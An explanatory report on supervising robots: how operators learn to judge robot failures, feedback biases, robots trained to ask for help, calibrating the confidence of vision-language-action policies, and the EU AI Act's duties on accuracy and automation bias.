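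When trainers show operators a robot's failures, which ones they choose matters more than how many. Operators can easily tell that a robot has failed when it freezes, so trainers should also show less obvious failures, such as the robot smoothly putting the wrong object in the bin. Many viewers in Violette and colleagues' 2026 study mistook a video of this for a success. Seeing a failure does not guarantee caution, though. In the 2016 evacuation experiment at Georgia Tech, people who had just watched a robot navigate badly still followed it.

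Practice without the machine is also useful, because operators need some skill of their own to judge its output. Gegoff and colleagues had participants complete 20 missions by hand before introducing the Recommender.

### Feedback after each decision

Whether operators do better than the machine depends on how often they are right to overrule it, and feedback lets them find out how often that is. In Schuler's experiment, people who received feedback after every trial gradually moved towards the best strategy.

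Other results are less encouraging. Gegoff and colleagues told participants after every mission whether the plan and the information had been correct, but they still accepted about a third of the better aid's wrong plans. Holland and Neyedli's participants also learned the right answer every time, yet their trust hardly followed changes in the aid's accuracy. Everyone in these three experiments received feedback, so they can't show how much it helped.

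Feedback outside the laboratory has a bias that designers have to correct. Operators who check only alerts will find out about every false alarm but almost none of the misses. They will probably come to trust alerts less and the absence of an alert more, whatever the machine's real hit rate.

A rescue team can correct this by hiding dummies on a hillside and flying the drone over them. If the software finds 16 of 20, its true hit rate is probably between 56% and 94%. That range is wide, but it is much better than no information about misses. The team can also repeat the test at dusk.

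### Robots that ask for help

A robot that acts on its own could leave its supervisor free until it needs help. Many robots follow fixed rules for requesting help, such as alerting the supervisor after a certain time without movement. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) instead trained a robot to ask when it was unlikely to make progress alone and a person could probably help. They used data from 134 simulated exploration runs.

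Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. While checking the labels it gave to objects, they could guide it by placing a waypoint on a map. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with fixed rules and one with the learned method. The fixed rules raised an alert if the robot moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for ten seconds.

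| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (out of 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Judging by the averages, the learned method cut useless alerts from about nine per session to four, while useful ones fell only from eight to about seven. Participants said alerts helped most when they were busy checking objects. Their trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the three sessions, so the better results did not depend on a change in trust.

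An alert counted as useful if the operator stepped in and the robot then explored new ground. The robot might have done so anyway, so Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations in simulation with and without the operator's help. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help, so the interventions seem to have made a difference.

### How often a robot recognises that it is about to fail

The 63% is the share of alerts that were useful, which doesn't show what share of failures the robot recognised. If a robot that would fail 30 times without help raises 24 useful alerts and 14 useless ones, 63% of its alerts are useful and it has caught 80% of the failures. If it raises 15 useful alerts and nine useless ones, the share is again about 63%, but it has caught only half the failures. Supervisors who treat silence as a sign that the robot needs no help have to know how many failures come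 without an alert, and they can't work that out from a count of useful alerts.

No single failure-detection rate holds for all robots, or even for one robot. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a robot that asked for help before every movement would detect all of its failures. Operators also need to know how early the warnings come, since a warning two seconds before a robot drops a glass is useless to a supervisor who needs five seconds to react. Fixed rules like those in the Spot experiment give no advance warning, because they respond only after the robot has been stuck for a while.

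For robots that run on learned policies, researchers have mostly tried to improve the policy's estimate of its own chance of success. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) examines policies that turn images and instructions into movements, and reports that their confidence did not match how often they succeeded. It proposes two corrections that require little computation, which are combining the confidence from several wordings of the same instruction and rescaling the confidence separately for each part of a movement.

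More recent methods learn from the outcomes of whole tasks. *VLAConf* (2026) scores how well successful demonstrations cover a situation, then uses recorded successes and failures to convert the score into a probability. It was also tested on real robots. *CalVLA* (2026) trains the policy's own confidence on task outcomes, without a separate failure detector. It recommends judging the confidence estimates together with the robot's performance, which is sensible because a robot that always fails and always predicts failure has perfect confidence estimates.

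A robot's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still give no warning of particular failures. This happens, for example, if a robot succeeds in 70 of 100 attempts and reports 70% confidence before each one. To be useful to a supervisor, its confidence has to be lower before the 30 failures than before the 70 successes.

Failure is hard to recognise even after an attempt has ended. In a 2026 test by Guru and colleagues, the best AI model correctly classified only about half of the videos of completed attempts, although it had to name the kind of failure as well as detect one.

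Overconfidence can also make a robot ask for help too often. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that lists enough possible actions to include a right one with a chosen probability. The robot can act if the list has one option and ask if it has several. If the underlying model is often confident in wrong options, the lists have to be longer to maintain that probability, so the robot asks more often. The paper made the model less overconfident by having it estimate what the person wants separately from which actions would achieve it, and the robot then asked for help less often.

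### What EU law asks of makers

The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, turns some of these remedies into duties for makers of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires them to state a system's level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to describe the system's capabilities and limitations clearly enough for those who deploy it to understand.

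The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not specify which measure to declare. The maker of the search drone could therefore declare only that it is 80% accurate, which would not help a rescuer much.

*Article 14* requires makers to supply the system in a way that enables its overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine automatically or too much. Awareness may not help much. Gegoff and colleagues warned everyone who used the 90% aid that it was not perfect, but the users still accepted a third of its wrong plans. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on makers, does not adequately address how design and context cause over-reliance. A rescue service that gives its operators too little time to check alerts can cause over-reliance however good the manual is.

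These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set a date of 2 August 2026 for listed sensitive uses, such as biometrics, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In 2026, the EU adopted an amendment that postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. It also exempts machinery, which includes many robots, from most of the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

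Makers also lack most of the technical standards that would show them how to comply. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date. That standard covers quality management, not how to measure accuracy.
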